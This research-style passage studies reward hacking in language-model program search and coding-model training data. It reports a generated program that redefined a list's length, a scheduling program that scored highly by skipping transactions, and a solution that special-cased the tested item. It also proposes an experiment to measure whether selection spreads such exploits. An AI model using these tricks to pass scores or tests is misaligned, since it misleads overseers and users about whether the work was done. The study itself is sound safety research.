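Selection is easier to observe in systems that search for programs, because each program is scored directly, without training an agent on it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models edit a program repeatedly and keeps versions that score well. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

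Before a search began, another model checked the set-up for known kinds of reward hacking. It caught many common problems, but exploits still appeared often during the searches. In one search, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. The users had to find such exploits, rewrite the scoring code and start again. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so their study can't show whether exploits became more common from one round to the next.

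*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of an exploit spreading. It covers 600 searches over five tasks, using three search methods and up to 200 rounds per search. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 transactions as efficiently as possible. The best program scored about five times as high as the baseline but scheduled only three of the transactions.

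In the worst search on this task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. The search kept building on the exploit because it scored well. When the researchers excluded programs that left out transactions, the method's advantage over independent sampling fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times.

Selection can spread an exploit only after some candidate program has produced it. Exploits that the score missed won only 3 of 120 scheduling searches, each time with a program that left transactions out. The researchers found no exploits among 240 winners on two mathematical tasks, where the scorer checked the program's output properly. They also found none among 118 winners when they repeated the scheduling task with a different language model.

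Reporting only the best of many searches makes a rare exploit much more visible. If each search has a 2.5% chance of producing one and the exploit beats every honest program, the chance that the best of 40 searches is an exploit is

$$1-(1-0.025)^{40}\approx 64\%$$

The best-of-16 calculation assumed that errors follow a normal distribution, in which huge errors almost never occur. In the scheduling task, a few programs had enormous errors, and almost all of the winning program's apparent advantage was not real.

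These rates don't carry over to reward code. A program can produce any output that the scorer accepts, while reward code normally affects the score only through what an agent learns to do, and a robot can't redefine the length of a list. But exploits can spread in the same way. If throwing a package scores higher than pushing it, and later candidates inherit the code that led the robot to throw, selection can multiply that code.

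### Wrong answers that pass the tests

Training data for coding models goes through a similar selection when developers keep only the attempts that pass automatic tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran 873 such attempts from the data behind a coding model alongside reference solutions. On cases that the task description mentioned, 19.4% of the attempts behaved differently from the reference. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of all 873 attempts to be wrong. One contained a special exception for the exact item that the test checked.

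The executed comparisons are solid evidence that the programs differ, but only language models judged whether a difference was a mistake. The figure was between 6.4% and 10.5% in other model reviews. The audit also doesn't report what share of attempts were wrong in this way before the tests filtered them, so it can't show whether filtering raised or lowered that share.

In Rajan's audit, a language model asked to find wrong solutions that passed the tests succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and a stronger model succeeded on 57.8%. A score that a weak search can't exploit may therefore fail under a stronger one. Having a model write better tests didn't reliably solve the problem, because 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct solution. Only this last figure concerns automatically written graders, since Rajan doesn't describe the original tests as written by models.

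### An experiment that would show selection

To show that the search selects for exploits in reward code, researchers would need to save every candidate and record how the policy trained on it behaves. In each round, they would compare the share of exploits among all candidates with the share among the selected ones. The package task would suit this well because the simulator could detect a throw from the package's height and distance from the robot.

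The comparison should include only policies with similar success rates. A robot that can't move the package can't throw it either, so throwing could become more common just because the robots become more capable. But researchers shouldn't match policies on the whole selection score, because if it also rewards speed, they would remove the speed advantage that might cause the search to favour throwing.

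Some searches should choose at random among candidates that reach the required success rate, while the language model revises the code as usual. If throwing increases as much in these searches as in those that pick the highest score, the revisions are causing it. If it increases only in the latter, selection is the better explanation. The searches should run for many rounds, because an exploit may need several to appear and spread.

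The experiment would need about 58 independent searches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50%. Extra rounds in the same search don't count as independent, because their candidates share ancestors. If each search took as long as RDA's humanoid searches, 58 would take around 17,000 hours on an A100 processor. A grid world would need far less compute, but researchers would have to add a blind spot to the score deliberately, because the usual test, whether the agent reaches the goal, has almost none.

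Nobody appears to have run this experiment on generated reward code. A good starting point would be the software behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which includes two search methods that differ only in whether they rank candidates by the benchmark's reward or by a vision-language model's rating. Researchers could judge the behaviour of every candidate from both methods and track the share of exploits across rounds.

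Oved and colleagues already have much of the data for a version with ordinary programs, because they drew 8,000 independent programs for each task alongside their searches. The share of those programs that left transactions out would be the exploit rate without selection, which could be compared with the search in which the exploit took over.
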